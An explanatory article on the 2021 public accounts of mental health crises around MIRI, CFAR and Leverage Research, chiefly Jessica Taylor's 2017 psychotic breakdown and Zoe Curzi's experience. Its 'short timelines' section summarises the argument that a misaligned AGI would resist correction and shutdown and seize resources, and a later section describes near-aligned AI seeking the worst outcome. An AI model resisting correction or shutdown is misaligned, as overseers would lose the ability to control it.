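# The 2021 accounts of mental health crises around MIRI and CFAR

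## The organizations, the people and the order of events

In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, a small AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). It describes her 2017 psychotic breakdown and her workplace and friends at the time. She published a sequel, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), in December. Taylor wrote because Zoe Curzi had just described her own years at Leverage Research, a separate Bay Area group. Former employers, colleagues and friends replied at length, conceding some claims and denying others, and a few added their own accounts. They disagreed about whether people's illnesses were caused by the organizations, the ideas people took seriously there, particular friends or drugs, or had no unusual cause.

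### Two nonprofits and a forum

Taylor worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. By 2015 its researchers were looking, mostly through mathematics, for ways to build a machine smarter than people that would still act as people wish. MIRI was tiny, though it can sound like a large institution in the later arguments. According to its *2015 in review* (2016), the core research team grew from three people to six that year. Taylor arrived in August as one of four new full-time researchers. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, according to the figures in its *2017 in review* (2018).

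Outsiders found MIRI's research hard to judge. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, set up a special review of five papers and results that MIRI counted among its best, then gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the work. MIRI's researchers therefore had no settled outside opinion of their work's quality, and had to rely more than most scientists do on the judgment of a few colleagues.

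The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, taught reasoning techniques at workshops lasting several days. It had about ten staff members, but far more people attended its programs. CFAR (2017) counted 167 new alumni in 2016 and 275 in 2017, when it ran a major program more than once every three weeks.

CFAR had long presented itself as neutral about which causes its alumni took up, but in December 2016 Anna Salamon, one of its founders, announced a new direction in the post *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016). Two weeks later Zolayvar (2016) put up for discussion the claim that CFAR had revised its mission to focus partly on AI safety. Salamon was unhappy with the wording and offered her own: "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or something about as bad.) She admitted that she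 had not yet worked out how to put it clearly. Under this ambiguous mission, a guest who came to learn to think better was also a possible recruit to the effort to save the world. This appealed to at least one funder, Open Philanthropy, which granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant, says it was interested in the workshops mainly because they drew people closer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

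LessWrong, the forum where most of the accounts and replies appeared, described itself in 2016 as "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Yudkowsky started it in 2009, and his long series of essays there, known as the Sequences, gave the community much of its vocabulary. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. Many of those who voted on Taylor's account in 2021 knew the organizations firsthand, and some knew her.

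### How the circles overlapped

MIRI and CFAR grew out of a single organization and remained close. In the summer of 2013 they took over one floor of a building in downtown Berkeley (MIRI, 2013). For years afterwards their offices were side by side, with a lunch table in between that many MIRI employees seldom used. CFAR ran a summer program for MIRI in 2015 and 2016 to bring on new researchers. MIRI listed the 2017 program as one it had run with CFAR, while CFAR wrote that MIRI had not needed the program that year and that CFAR had gone ahead anyway. That November, staff from both organizations met for five days in what CFAR (2017) called an "attempted mind-meld". From 2018 they ran workshops together for computer scientists, which CFAR (2019) estimated took up about a third of its staff time.

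CFAR's staff and guests also overlapped. By mid-2017 everyone on its staff had attended a workshop as a participant, and a dozen alumni had trained as instructors. When CFAR tried to measure its effect on people's careers, it found that alumni who came to further events, volunteered, or moved to the San Francisco Bay Area reported larger gains in the good they expected to do. By CFAR's own measure, then, its successes tended to be the people who had become most involved. But keen people would get more involved anyway, so the figures do not show that moving to Berkeley helped anyone.

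Taylor says she spent most of her social time "in the community", and much of that on "debugging", in which one person helps another find and change the mental habits behind a problem. One of her most important friendships, with a housemate, formed largely around a shared interest in psychological self-improvement. A person in her position could have the same few people as colleagues, friends, housemates and informal therapists.

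The overlap between MIRI and CFAR had limits. MIRI's researchers proved theorems about idealized agents, while CFAR's instructors watched how real people make decisions, so their daily work had little in common. A wider community of friends, housemates and workshop alumni surrounded both organizations, and most of its members worked for neither. Several of the people whose breakdowns Taylor mentions were never on either payroll, and she concedes that responsibility is easier to assign at Leverage Research, where everyone knew who was inside and who was outside.

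### The people

Seven names recur throughout.

- Jessica Taylor took a master's degree at Stanford, chose MIRI over a job offer from Google, and worked there from August 2015 to June 2017.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a member of its research team, was the community's most influential writer.
- Nate Soares took over as MIRI's executive director in June 2015, as Soares told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that month, and was Taylor's boss.
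- Anna Salamon was the central figure at CFAR and also did work for MIRI. Taylor calls her the head of CFAR, but in 2017 the executive director was Pete Michaud.
- Michael Vassar was president of MIRI's predecessor from 2009 to 2012, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By 2017 he was a critic of both organizations, and Taylor talked with him often.
- Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, wrote the reply to Taylor that turned much of the argument toward Vassar.
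- Zoe Curzi is a former member of Leverage Research, and her essay prompted Taylor's.

### Psychosis and scrupulosity

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. The main signs are delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence), hallucinations (seeing or hearing what is not there) and disorganized speech or behavior. Some patients become catatonic, meaning they stop moving or responding. "Psychotic break" is an everyday term for the onset of psychosis. Psychosis is a set of symptoms, not a diagnosis, and it can accompany schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, some physical illnesses and certain drugs.

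Several nights without sleep can cause hallucinations and muddled thinking even in people with no psychiatric history, and these usually clear once the person sleeps. In someone prone to mania or psychosis, lost sleep can trigger an episode that does not clear so easily. But sleeplessness is also a common early symptom of such episodes, so if a person stops sleeping and then becomes psychotic, the order of events does not show whether the lost sleep caused the psychosis or was an early sign of it.

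Psychedelic drugs such as LSD distort perception for several hours in most users. A small minority develop a psychosis that outlasts the drug, and the risk is higher for people with a personal or family history of psychotic or bipolar illness. Heavy cannabis use and stimulants also carry risks. Taylor reports having a psychedelic trip and going three nights without sleep shortly before the worst of her illness.

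Work or friends may still have played a part, since severe stress can also help bring on an episode. But people build delusions out of whatever is around them. A devout person may believe that God has damned them, and someone who thinks all day about machines destroying the world may believe that they have begun to destroy it. An account can therefore be right about where its author's delusions got their content and still leave open what caused the illness.

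Scrupulosity is an obsessive fear of being evil or doing moral harm. Clinicians usually regard it as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A thought such as "I may have done something terrible" keeps coming back, and the sufferer tries to quiet it by checking, confessing, asking for reassurance or avoiding action, but the relief does not last. Classic cases concern sin, but the fear can equally concern secular duties. Sufferers often partly recognize that the fear is excessive, which distinguishes it from a delusion, though it can become delusional. Taylor uses the word for both kinds of experience. She felt scrupulous about writing anything critical of the community's institutions, and she also calls herself "intensely scrupulous" during the weeks when she believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world.

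### Short timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. People in the community call their estimates of when it will arrive their "timelines", and around 2017 "short" timelines meant within about five to twenty years.

People who held this belief thought everyone's life was at stake, and their argument ran roughly as follows. A machine able to do all human intellectual work can also do AI research, so it or its successors might soon far surpass their makers. Such a machine would pursue whatever goals its design and training had given it, and nobody knew a reliable way to make those goals match human ones. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after being switched off, so a machine with slightly wrong goals would have reason to resist correction and to take control of things that people need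 to live. On this argument, human extinction would happen by default, without any malice from the machine, unless somebody first found a way to give it the right goals.

Plenty of AI researchers rejected at least one step. For people who accepted every step, moving the expected date from, say, 2060 to 2025 meant that they and everyone they loved might have less than a decade to live. It also removed most of the time available to find a solution. Very few people worked on the problem full-time, so each could reasonably feel that their next few years mattered a lot.

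The belief spread quickly in early 2017. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that its staff attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, on the California coast, where Soares sat on a safety panel with people from DeepMind and OpenAI. Taylor remembers another attendee remarking that a "short timelines bug" was going around. She gathered that a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AGI was 5 to 15 years away. She also recalls someone who noticed that his estimates only ever got shorter and decided to make the whole change at once. This reasoning is sound, since a person who can predict which way their opinion will move should move it now, but someone following a fashion would reason the same way.

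MIRI gave its reasons publicly that April in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). Senior staff cited the money and talent flowing into AI, the leading laboratories that now named AGI as their aim, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had overtaken the best human Go players. They were impressed that AlphaGo had needed so few new ideas, and that existing techniques, given enough computing power, had met surprisingly few obstacles. This was ordinary evidence that a person could weigh without being influenced by others.

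The published conclusion was also mild. MIRI's researchers had no consensus, and their combined estimate gave a "medium-to-high probability" that AGI would not have arrived by 2035. Taylor recalls the leaders holding a much starker view, that everyone was likely to die within 20 years. Both can be true, because the published estimate pooled the views of a divided research staff and she is describing only the leaders. Still, a donor who read only the April statement would have had little idea of the mood she describes in the office.

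### Two chronologies

The events run from 2015 to 2019.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Soares becomes executive director of MIRI |
| August 2015 | Taylor joins MIRI |
| December 2016 | CFAR announces its focus on AI safety |
| Early 2017 | The Asilomar conference takes place; talk of short timelines spreads |
| April 2017 | MIRI announces its shift toward shorter timelines and says that it will keep some research private |
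| June 2017 | Taylor leaves MIRI |
| September–October 2017 | Taylor has a psychotic break and enters a psychiatric hospital |
| 2018 | MIRI and CFAR begin joint workshops for computer scientists |
| 2019 | Leverage Research breaks up in its original form; police arrest masked protesters at a CFAR event |

The publications all fall within four months of 2021.

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| September | A pseudonymous post about Leverage Research appears on LessWrong |
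| October | Curzi publishes her essay |
| By 17 October | Taylor publishes her first account |
| October | Alexander replies to Taylor; a pseudonymous commenter describes life at CFAR, and current and former staff respond |
| 18 December | Taylor publishes *Occupational Infohazards* |

Most of the events were therefore first described publicly about four years after they happened. Taylor says that she stayed silent largely out of fear, and that the friendly reception of Curzi's essay made it easier to speak. She compared the essay with her own experience point by point, and says that having someone else's account helped her remember. It may also have steered her toward the things that matched. She added corrections to both of her posts after former colleagues disputed her account of particular conversations. In one, she notes that Soares remembers one of his complaints as being about someone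 other than Vassar.

The people who answered Taylor also relied on memory, and sometimes on hearsay. Alexander wrote that he did not have hard evidence for all of his points, and after speaking with Vassar he updated his comment to say that Vassar disagreed with his assessment. Very little private writing from 2017 has come out on either side. One exception is a message Vassar sent on 9 October 2017, soon after Taylor's breakdown, which Taylor quotes in her second post.

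## Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage Research

Zoe Curzi's group, Leverage Research, had much less to do with AI than MIRI or CFAR did. Geoff Anders founded it in 2011, and in its first few years the staff considered working on AGI but decided it was too risky. They worked on understanding and improving the human mind instead. According to a draft history and FAQ (Leverage Research, 2023), they reasoned that researchers who understood the mind well enough could improve their own and then make further discoveries faster. From April 2012 they did part of this work in secret. By 2014 they thought psychological training was the most promising route, and they turned down a $10 million venture fund to concentrate on it. About 45 people were involved at the project's peak, and its nonprofit side cost $3.8 million over eight and a half years.

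The psychology began with Connection Theory, an account of human belief and action that Anders devised in 2008. Its best-known tool was "charting", which meant drawing a person's beliefs and goals as boxes joined by arrows, to work out what would have to change for the person to change. In 2014 the researchers added "belief reporting", an introspective test of whether a person believes a statement or its opposite.

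LessWrong readers who looked at the theory early on were unimpressed. According to one forum member's later summary, Yudkowsky asked what it predicted that ordinary cognitive science did not. Anders answered, roughly, that it made no such general predictions, but that a detailed map of one person's beliefs allowed good predictions about that person. Another reader replied that anyone who studies a single person at length will get better at predicting that person, whatever theory they hold. The training was similarly hard to evaluate. The staff grew more optimistic because people who tried the methods seemed to be improving, but those judging the improvement were mostly colleagues who hoped to see it.

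### The "common knowledge" post

In September 2021 someone using the name BayAreaHuman posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* on LessWrong. Leverage 1.0 was the original project, which ended in 2019. BayAreaHuman had befriended a few members between 2016 and 2018, did not feel harmed by the group, and wanted to write down facts that people near Leverage took for granted but outsiders had never heard. Anders was then raising money for a reorganized Leverage and had just received a small grant from Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's grant program.

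BayAreaHuman wrote that perhaps half the members lived in an apartment building that Leverage ran, and that the group particularly encouraged new members to move in. Members signed an agreement that barred them from publishing almost anything. One member got a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on unrelated subjects without permission. Members understood that they were volunteering as guinea pigs for experiments in changing beliefs and group dynamics. The stated plan was to develop better theories of people and civilization while building power, and then to take over the government of the United States or the world so that humanity would coordinate better.

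Paid members also had charting or debugging sessions with a "trainer", who judged their work and acted as their therapist. This combination is risky even if every trainer means well, because an employee may have to choose between holding something back in therapy, which can look uncooperative, and revealing their weaknesses to their boss. BayAreaHuman knew people outside Leverage who said charting had helped them greatly, but had also heard members say that a lot of it left them feeling dissociated and fragmented in ways they found hard to reverse.

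BayAreaHuman avoided the word "cult" and preferred "high-demand group", a more specific term for organizations that ask for unusual commitment and control much of their members' lives. BayAreaHuman took no position on whether the project had done more good than harm. Some former members felt severely harmed, while others thought it was a deeply worthwhile experiment.

These factual claims have held up fairly well. A LessWrong commenter with contacts in the group reviewed the post and found that every concrete point seemed true or reasonable to the commenter or at least one contact, though the post fitted the later years best. Leverage has confirmed the secrecy, the psychological experimentation and the long hours. It classes the post among "reputational attacks" and points out that BayAreaHuman gave the Cowen grant as the reason for writing it. BayAreaHuman stated that reason openly, and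 it does not affect whether the claims are true.

A former employee writing as prevlev anon gave a very different account, describing kind colleagues who respected personal boundaries and the best intellectual environment of the writer's life. The writer said the worst part of working at Leverage was hostility from effective altruists and rationalists, including hate mail, but also knew of at least two former employees who had significant negative experiences there. The commenter who checked the post also reported that someone had emailed Leverage's friends, calling the post an unwarranted attack and urging them to fill the thread with good experiences. The commenter thought many of the favorable accounts were honest. But if friends of the group were asked to write, the thread is not a reliable guide to how many former members were happy.

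The question of consent also arose outside Leverage, in the Pareto Fellowship, a summer program of the Centre for Effective Altruism that Leverage helped to staff. Leverage hired four of the 18 fellows. Leverage Research recalls participants reporting very positive experiences. One former fellow commented on BayAreaHuman's post that the program had felt like a social and psychological experiment to which participants had not given informed consent, and that some had not known Leverage was involved.

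### What Curzi described

Curzi published *My Experience with Leverage Research* under her own name on Medium on 13 October 2021. It describes living in the group from 2017 to 2019, whereas BayAreaHuman had described the group's structure from outside.

Curzi wrote that members meant to save the world and imagined taking over the US government as part of that. Some spoke of Anders as perhaps the best philosopher who had ever lived. She calls this outlook the "rarity narrative", a group's belief that only it or its leader can do what the world needs. BayAreaHuman had also reported this belief, writing that members thought theirs was the only plan that could work and that nobody outside the organization could succeed at saving the world. A person who believes this will find it hard to leave over bad treatment, because leaving means giving up on the world as well as the job. Complaints also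 start to look petty beside the future of humanity. BayAreaHuman warned that people who think a project is one of very few that matter will tolerate unsound arrangements they would reject anywhere else.

Curzi wrote that trainers debugged people whose housing or pay they could influence, and that members came to fear harmful "mental objects", sometimes called demons, that could pass from one person to another. She also described the project's psychological effects on her after it ended.

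Curzi's essay describes a member who believed he was learning from Immanuel Kant, live across time. A reader who had not been at Leverage asked how anyone could have missed that he was having a breakdown. Another commenter answered that people miss psychosis all the time. An acquaintance of theirs had said that God was talking to him through his cereal box, and a mutual friend took it for a metaphor. People make allowances for someone they know and trust, so even an ordinary group can miss the signs. A third reader suggested that Leverage had made the mistake easier, since some people there held séances and cleaned away negative energy with crystals, and a man who really believed he was talking to Kant might have seemed unusually good at such practices. Someone else insisted that Curzi's complaint was that the group treated a psychotic break as an achievement, which is a more serious charge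 than failing to notice one.

In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a person who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 vouched for much of Curzi's account and found the rest consistent with what they had seen. The visitor said members thought human nature could be changed almost at will and planned to turn themselves into people like Elon Musk and take over the world. Members "worked" about 80 hours a week, which they took as proof that their productivity coaching was effective. The visitor rated Leverage as more "reality-distorting" than MIRI or CFAR. But nobody had asked the visitor to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and there had been no talk of demons.

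The absence of demons is weak evidence against Curzi's account, because she arrived three years later. A member who had left to work on Reserve, a cryptocurrency company that grew out of Leverage, remembered that the group began to split into subgroups around 2017 and wrote that this made their own testimony unreliable for anything after that date. Much of the disagreement between happy and unhappy former members may arise because they belonged to the group at different times.

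### How Leverage answered

Anders replied within days. He wrote that he did not plan to push back or defend himself, and that he thought the essay was basically honest and had taken incredible courage to write. In a public letter he then promised to reimburse employees for therapy they had paid for, to publish more about the research that had gone wrong, and to provide four intermediaries for people who did not trust Leverage enough to approach it directly. The letter also said that Leverage would publicly dissociate itself from the rationalist community. One of the intermediaries was Anna Salamon of CFAR. She and Anders discussed Curzi's essay and the history behind it in a livestream on 23 October, which survives mainly as audio and as the *Transcript for Geoff Anders and Anna Salamon's Oct. 23 conversation*.

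Leverage Research's position had hardened by 2023. It accepted that Curzi had genuinely negative experiences but disputed her account "on much of the substance and implication". It did not list the statements it thought false, so readers have to assess her claims individually.

Curzi wrote that Anders had everyone who left sign an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of Leverage. A reader in the discussion of *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* found this alarming and asked to see the wording, since outsiders cannot judge an employer whose former staff are not allowed to criticize it. Leverage later released the text of an information agreement from the 2019 breakup and explained that the agreement had relied more on social pressure than on law. This confirms that departing members had an agreement, and it fits Curzi's word "unofficial". Social pressure may have been enough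 to keep someone quiet if nearly all their friends and housemates had signed the same document.

Leverage has said much less about power and ambition. Its history describes a culture with few formal hierarchies, which is hard to reconcile with supervisors who doubled as therapists, and does not address the claim that trainers had influence over people's housing or pay. It neither confirms nor denies a plan to take over a government. Leverage describes "heroic responsibility", an attempt to take on as many of the world's problems as possible, and concedes that the project was hubristic "in a sense".

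Curzi's description of mental objects is the strangest part of her account, but it has turned out to be one of the better supported. In 2018 the staff began what they now call intention research. It grew out of "bodywork", in which a trainer directed a person's attention through light touch, and it developed into detailed readings of one another's unspoken signals. A Leverage representative later wrote that the work had brought up distressing material and that people seemed to harm one another unintentionally through what looked like nonverbal communication. This is close to what Curzi described, in more clinical language. Neither version requires that anything passed between minds. If people learn to treat a faint bodily feeling as evidence of what a colleague is doing to them, ordinary tension between rival teams will feel like an attack, and no one will have a way to check whether it is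 one.

Anders dissolved the project in June 2019. Leverage Research blames inexperienced management, teams that had stopped cooperating, and intention research. It says he acted when some researchers appeared to be suffering from the intention research. Outsiders heard none of this at the time. The notice on Leverage's website said only that the groups were "splitting off to run their own projects". Anonymoose (2019), the 2014 visitor under another name, copied the notice onto the Effective Altruism Forum and asked where the staff had gone.

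### The inquiry and Cathleen's defense

Later in October 2021, Leverage announced an inquiry into members' experiences, which it ran itself by talking to former members. It concluded that experiences had been generally positive, but that three to five of about 45 people had had very negative ones. The report listed seven mistakes, including disdain for conventional wisdom, too much tolerance for conflict, and a habit of looking for psychological solutions to everything.

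The commenter who had checked BayAreaHuman's claims found the figure of three to five plausible and thought well of the report, but noted that people with largely negative experiences had refused to talk to the investigators. The inquiry most needed evidence from these people, but they were unlikely to give it to an investigation run by the organization they blamed. The figure is therefore better read as a minimum.

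In December 2021 Cathleen, Leverage's former head of operations, published *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, a long essay defending the project. She thought neighboring organizations had treated Leverage badly by refusing to acknowledge its contributions and discouraging people from joining. She also found it odd to suppose that the leaders had spent six years trying to brainwash everyone, succeeded in the seventh, and then shut the project down. Leverage Research calls her essay the most accurate account yet published. Several LessWrong readers felt more sympathy for the members after reading it, but still saw no evidence of the psychological discoveries she thought had made the effort worthwhile.

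Yet the inquiry's count of three to five includes Cathleen as well as Curzi, and parts of their stories are alike. Colleagues whom Cathleen had supported for years turned against her, and she never learned why. Her trainers had formed an unfavorable view of her "mental setup", which people hinted at but never stated. When she wrote, only one person from the group had since contacted her just to see how she was. She was defending Leverage, so she had no reason to invent this, and it is probably the best evidence that Curzi's complaints about the trainers were not just one unhappy member's view.

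Journalists and former insiders have continued to disagree about what mattered most. Lydia Laurenson later published *The Inside Story of Leverage Research*. Oliver Habryka, a former Leverage intern whom Leverage considers an opponent, judged that almost all of it was literally true but that it largely emphasized the wrong things.

When Anders closed the original Leverage project, its members got one month's notice and, in some cases, a small amount of money to tide them over. Leverage still exists as a smaller institute that mainly studies the history of science, publishes its work and keeps clearer boundaries between work and private life. Cathleen advised anyone starting a similar project to make sure that people keep up friendships, family ties and hobbies outside it, because the more of a person's plans depend on one group, the more every disagreement inside it threatens them.

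## Jessica Taylor's account of her breakdown

Jessica Taylor thought that most of what people found troubling at Leverage Research had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She wrote about her illness in two posts. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, from October 2021, compares her years in Berkeley with Curzi's at Leverage and covers the illness in a few paragraphs. *Occupational Infohazards*, from December, describes the illness almost day by day, because commenters on the first post had told her she left out the real causes.

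### From Stanford to the summer of 2017

Google had offered Taylor a job in machine learning research, and MIRI offered her less money to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act as people wish. She thought alignment probably mattered far more than anything she would do at Google. She had also found several ideas in the Sequences she had already reached on her own, and she liked the prospect of colleagues who took such ideas seriously.

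In 2015, people were already worried that MIRI was a "cult" because its members held unusual beliefs and thought everyone's future depended on them and a few others. Taylor was not worried, because she reasoned that unusual beliefs are fine if they are reasonable, and that rare kinds of research have occasionally changed history.

For a while she enjoyed the work very much. She thinks some of her best research was her part in logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. In a later comment she wrote that she really liked MIRI and CFAR in 2015 and 2016, and that things got bad in 2017.

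By her account, the change came with the belief in short timelines and the research secrecy that followed. She doubted that AGI was near, and people tried hard to change her mind. One person told her that to hold her view she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging such questions. Taylor later added that Yudkowsky would reject this way of arguing. Curzi's essay lists common after-effects of leaving a cult, and Taylor says she had most of them in 2017, even before she became psychotic.

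Soares also remembers those last months as difficult. Replying under *Occupational Infohazards*, he wrote that her research had declined, as far as he could judge, and that they met more often to see whether they could fix the problem or should part ways. He said he would eventually have fired her if she had stayed and her work had not recovered. Such a decline would fit Taylor's account of growing strain, but it could also have been an early sign of illness or have come from a disagreement about which research was worth doing. Scott Alexander at first thought she had been borderline psychotic while still working at MIRI, but he apologized for the confusion after she corrected him.

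### September and October 2017

Taylor's breakdown began three to four months after she left. She took a psychedelic in Berkeley as part of an attempt to fix several deep psychological problems at once, a plan she now calls "overly ambitious". She had used psychedelics before. During the trip she talked about "exiting" civilization and about people's identities as cover stories, and she did not sleep that night. She still went to a family gathering planned for the next day, partly to overcome her habit of dwelling on what might go wrong. She lost a second night of sleep, returned to Berkeley and lost a third.

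Then she began to hallucinate. The door of her house shimmered like a mirage and seemed to beckon her. She walked around town, got lost, and phoned a friend who had left MIRI when she did. He remembers that she took a few minutes to find the names of the cross streets and was shuffling around in a daze when he found her. He thinks her sudden inability to look after herself was the first clear sign of an emergency. Before that, she had mostly seemed like someone kept awake by anxiety in a stressful year.

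Her friends looked after her at home for about a week. They judged whether she was well by whether she slept, and she felt that they would keep pressing her until she did. One morning she texted them that she had slept, but her housemate had heard her walking around in the night. When a friend raised this, she could think of nothing better to say than "oops, I lied". Taylor believes the pressure made things worse, because she lay in bed for much of the day worrying about whether she would sleep. She says that a medication Vassar suggested for her sleep also turned out to intensify the psychosis.

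One friend tested her reasoning by asking her to prove a fact about complex numbers. She gave a geometric argument, but he wanted an algebraic one, and she could not produce it. She believes he used this to persuade the others that she could no longer do mathematics, and she objects that very few people could have passed the test even on a good day. Her objection is fair, but her thinking had deteriorated. Some days later she tried to write FizzBuzz, a programming exercise for beginners, and could not get it to work.

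Her mood swung violently. When she stepped out into sunlight, she had perhaps the most ecstatic experience of her life, but soon afterwards she believed she had ruined some kind of ritual and felt ashamed. She came to feel that she could only steer in the wrong direction. When a friend sat on her bed and touched her fingers, Taylor was so afraid of harming her that she froze completely. The friend noticed that she was breathing abnormally and called for emergency help. At the hospital, an intravenous sedative ended the catatonia, and the staff sent her home. Taylor thinks another new medication may have contributed to the freezing.

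One night she climbed out of her window to test whether the world outside had become very strange and her friends were keeping her from it. A friend found her and walked her back. Someone called her parents, who arrived the next day and took her to an emergency room. She lay catatonic there for about two days before going to a psychiatric hospital.

She spent one to two weeks in the hospital and two weeks in a halfway house. She was then severely depressed for months, and four years later she had still not fully recovered. While ill, she seriously considered suicide, until she decided that moving toward it would do others even more harm.

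Nobody had asked Taylor whether she wanted to go into hospital. There, she was afraid of other patients, had almost no real conversation with anyone, and learned mostly to comply, which included attending compulsory improvisation classes. In October 2021 she wrote that her friends' attempts to treat her had mostly made the problem worse. But by December she called their decision to send her to a psychiatric institution reasonable in retrospect, and thought they had done better than most people would have.

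### The delusions and the work

Taylor connects nearly everything she believed or imagined in this period with something from her job or her social circle.

| What she believed or imagined | What she connects it with |
|---|---|
| She had created hell and was in it | Discussions of AI that might torture people on a vast scale |
| She was intrinsically evil and could steer only toward harm | Friends' talk of "pessimizing", or intentionally doing the wrong thing |
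| She could destroy everything, or control people, through subtle movements of her mind | Warnings that a blog post about AI forecasting could endanger the world |
| She had started World War 3 | Colleagues who seemed to hold knowledge dangerous enough to do similar damage |
| A MIRI executive might assassinate her | Research on how an ideal agent should respond to threats |
| Everyone around her was taking part in a cover-up | MIRI's rules on secrecy |

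The torture scenarios rest on the argument that nearly succeeding at giving a machine human values can be worse than failing outright. If researchers gave a machine an accurate description of everything people value, a single error that reversed the sign would make it seek the worst possible world by that standard. A machine that knew nothing of human values might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to make anyone suffer.

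Yudkowsky proposed safety measures against this danger on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. One was to avoid building a full description of human values into the machine. Taylor also recalls Soares talking about "hellscapes" and drawing a graph of how good the future would be at different degrees of alignment. The curve stayed near zero for badly aligned machines, fell below zero for nearly aligned ones, and rose above zero only when alignment was excellent.

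Soares remembers mentioning hellscapes only rarely and in passing, mostly when someone else had brought up fates worse than death. He would then explain that he did not worry about them because human values are such a small target that anyone who could aim an AI well enough to land near them could probably hit them exactly. He wrote that he has never thought about such fates in detail and advises others not to. He has since heard that talking freely about enormous disasters may trigger psychotic episodes in people prone to them. He finds this a much better reason for milder language than the one people gave him at the time, which was that established AI researchers would not take the field seriously.

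Taylor inferred that such thinking was "part of my job" because MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy and people there regarded these scenarios as relevant to it. When a commenter asked whether anyone had told her that she needed to imagine them in graphic detail, she said no. She originally wrote that another part of her job was to imagine herself as the person creating the worst possible AI, but she later revised this to say only that the models implied this could be important.

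The friend who found her on the street, who had also worked at MIRI, disputed even the weaker claim. He wrote that nobody there would have thought the details of such suffering could help with alignment research, that people would generally have frowned on dwelling on them, and that the subject mostly would not have come up. Taylor answered that it is hard to judge an abstract claim about suffering without picturing the suffering, and that some people are better at this than others. Her answer is plausible, but in giving it she also concedes that MIRI supplied only the general idea and that the vivid part came from her own way of thinking.

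Taylor's research on extortion was more directly part of her job. An agent that always gives in to threats invites more of them, so decision theorists ask what policy an ideal agent should commit to in advance. She writes that this research "came to life" when she imagined someone threatening her with a gun. She describes these assassination fantasies as paranoid and as a cognitive error, and says she would have bet strongly against anything like them happening, though she did fear milder retaliation.

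### From responsibility to scrupulosity

Taylor describes how her view of herself changed gradually between encountering the ideas at work and coming to believe that she was evil. The following summary of her argument combines the two posts.

1. AGI will probably arrive within about 20 years and decide whether humanity survives.
2. Hardly anyone else is able to solve alignment, so Taylor has to.
3. Someone with that much influence over the future can also ruin it, even through an act as small as writing a blog post.
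4. With so much at stake, any bad motive in her could be catastrophic, and she must keep searching herself for one.
5. She could discuss little of this openly, and under constant stress the search turned into a delusion that she was evil.

Her former colleague confirms the mood at the start of this chain. He wrote that people he and Taylor respected had decided the world would end "uncomfortably soon" and were making it extremely difficult for others to check their work. He listed the burden of responsibility for the far future first among the causes of her breakdown, together with the belief that MIRI was uniquely essential and the encouragement to take all this seriously. He was not simply siding with her, since he had rejected her claims about the torture scenarios.

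The pressure also came from outside MIRI's office. The *Asterisk* magazine article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* identifies an implicit promise in the Sequences that anyone who learns to think better can join a small elite shaping the future of humanity. A reader who believes this may feel flattered at first and later feel they have no excuse for failing.

Taylor went further. She describes noting, over time, how other people were not up to the problem, until it seemed "uniquely my job" to solve it. Even if MIRI was essential, it does not follow that the job was uniquely hers, because nobody there had to solve the problem alone.

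Soares believes that people alive today, especially those working on AI, can affect the future enormously. But he thinks MIRI's researchers had less of this influence than those at the top laboratories, and he never expected them to cause astronomical harm by default. He would not blame alignment researchers more than anyone else for a catastrophe merely because they had been closer to it. His best guess is that Taylor misunderstood him. He remembers telling her that she was free to disagree, to offset his authority as her boss, and he accepts that this did not work.

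Taylor may have been right about the message she received even if Soares is right about what he believed. Several people had told her that talking openly about AI could bring disaster closer. She asks whether it is surprising that, after more than a year of this, she came to believe she could destroy everything with her mind. That belief is very different from the warnings, which concerned published research that other people might use rather than private thoughts. But she says she had already spent months before the breakdown worrying that she might be "destroying everything" by going down certain mental paths. If she remembers this correctly, she began to worry about her thoughts as well as publications while she was still sane.

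The search for bad motives is the weakest part of the reasoning and probably did the most damage. Taylor asks how anyone with "even an ounce of bad in you" could feel comfortable when so much depends on them. Everyone has at least that much, so having it is no reason to think oneself unusually dangerous. Doing nothing doesn't avoid harm either, because if the work is needed, abandoning it also leads to deaths. A second friend, who talked with her after returning to town, remembers her saying that it might be wrong to do anything that could possibly harm others, which ruled out nearly every action. She was afraid she would not learn fast enough for the good she did to outweigh the harm. No one could meet that standard, which is typical of scrupulosity. Taylor says she eventually gave it up and learned to live with her potential for harm by trying to reduce it while also doing some good.

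Taylor writes that she already had the kind of scrupulosity common among effective altruists, so this fear did not come entirely from MIRI. She suspects many of them feel that something bad will happen to them because they could help a great many people but do much less than they could. Her former colleague, who worked in the same office, says he had basically none of her anxiety about being irredeemably bad. The argument from responsibility probably did the most harm to people who already half believed its conclusion.

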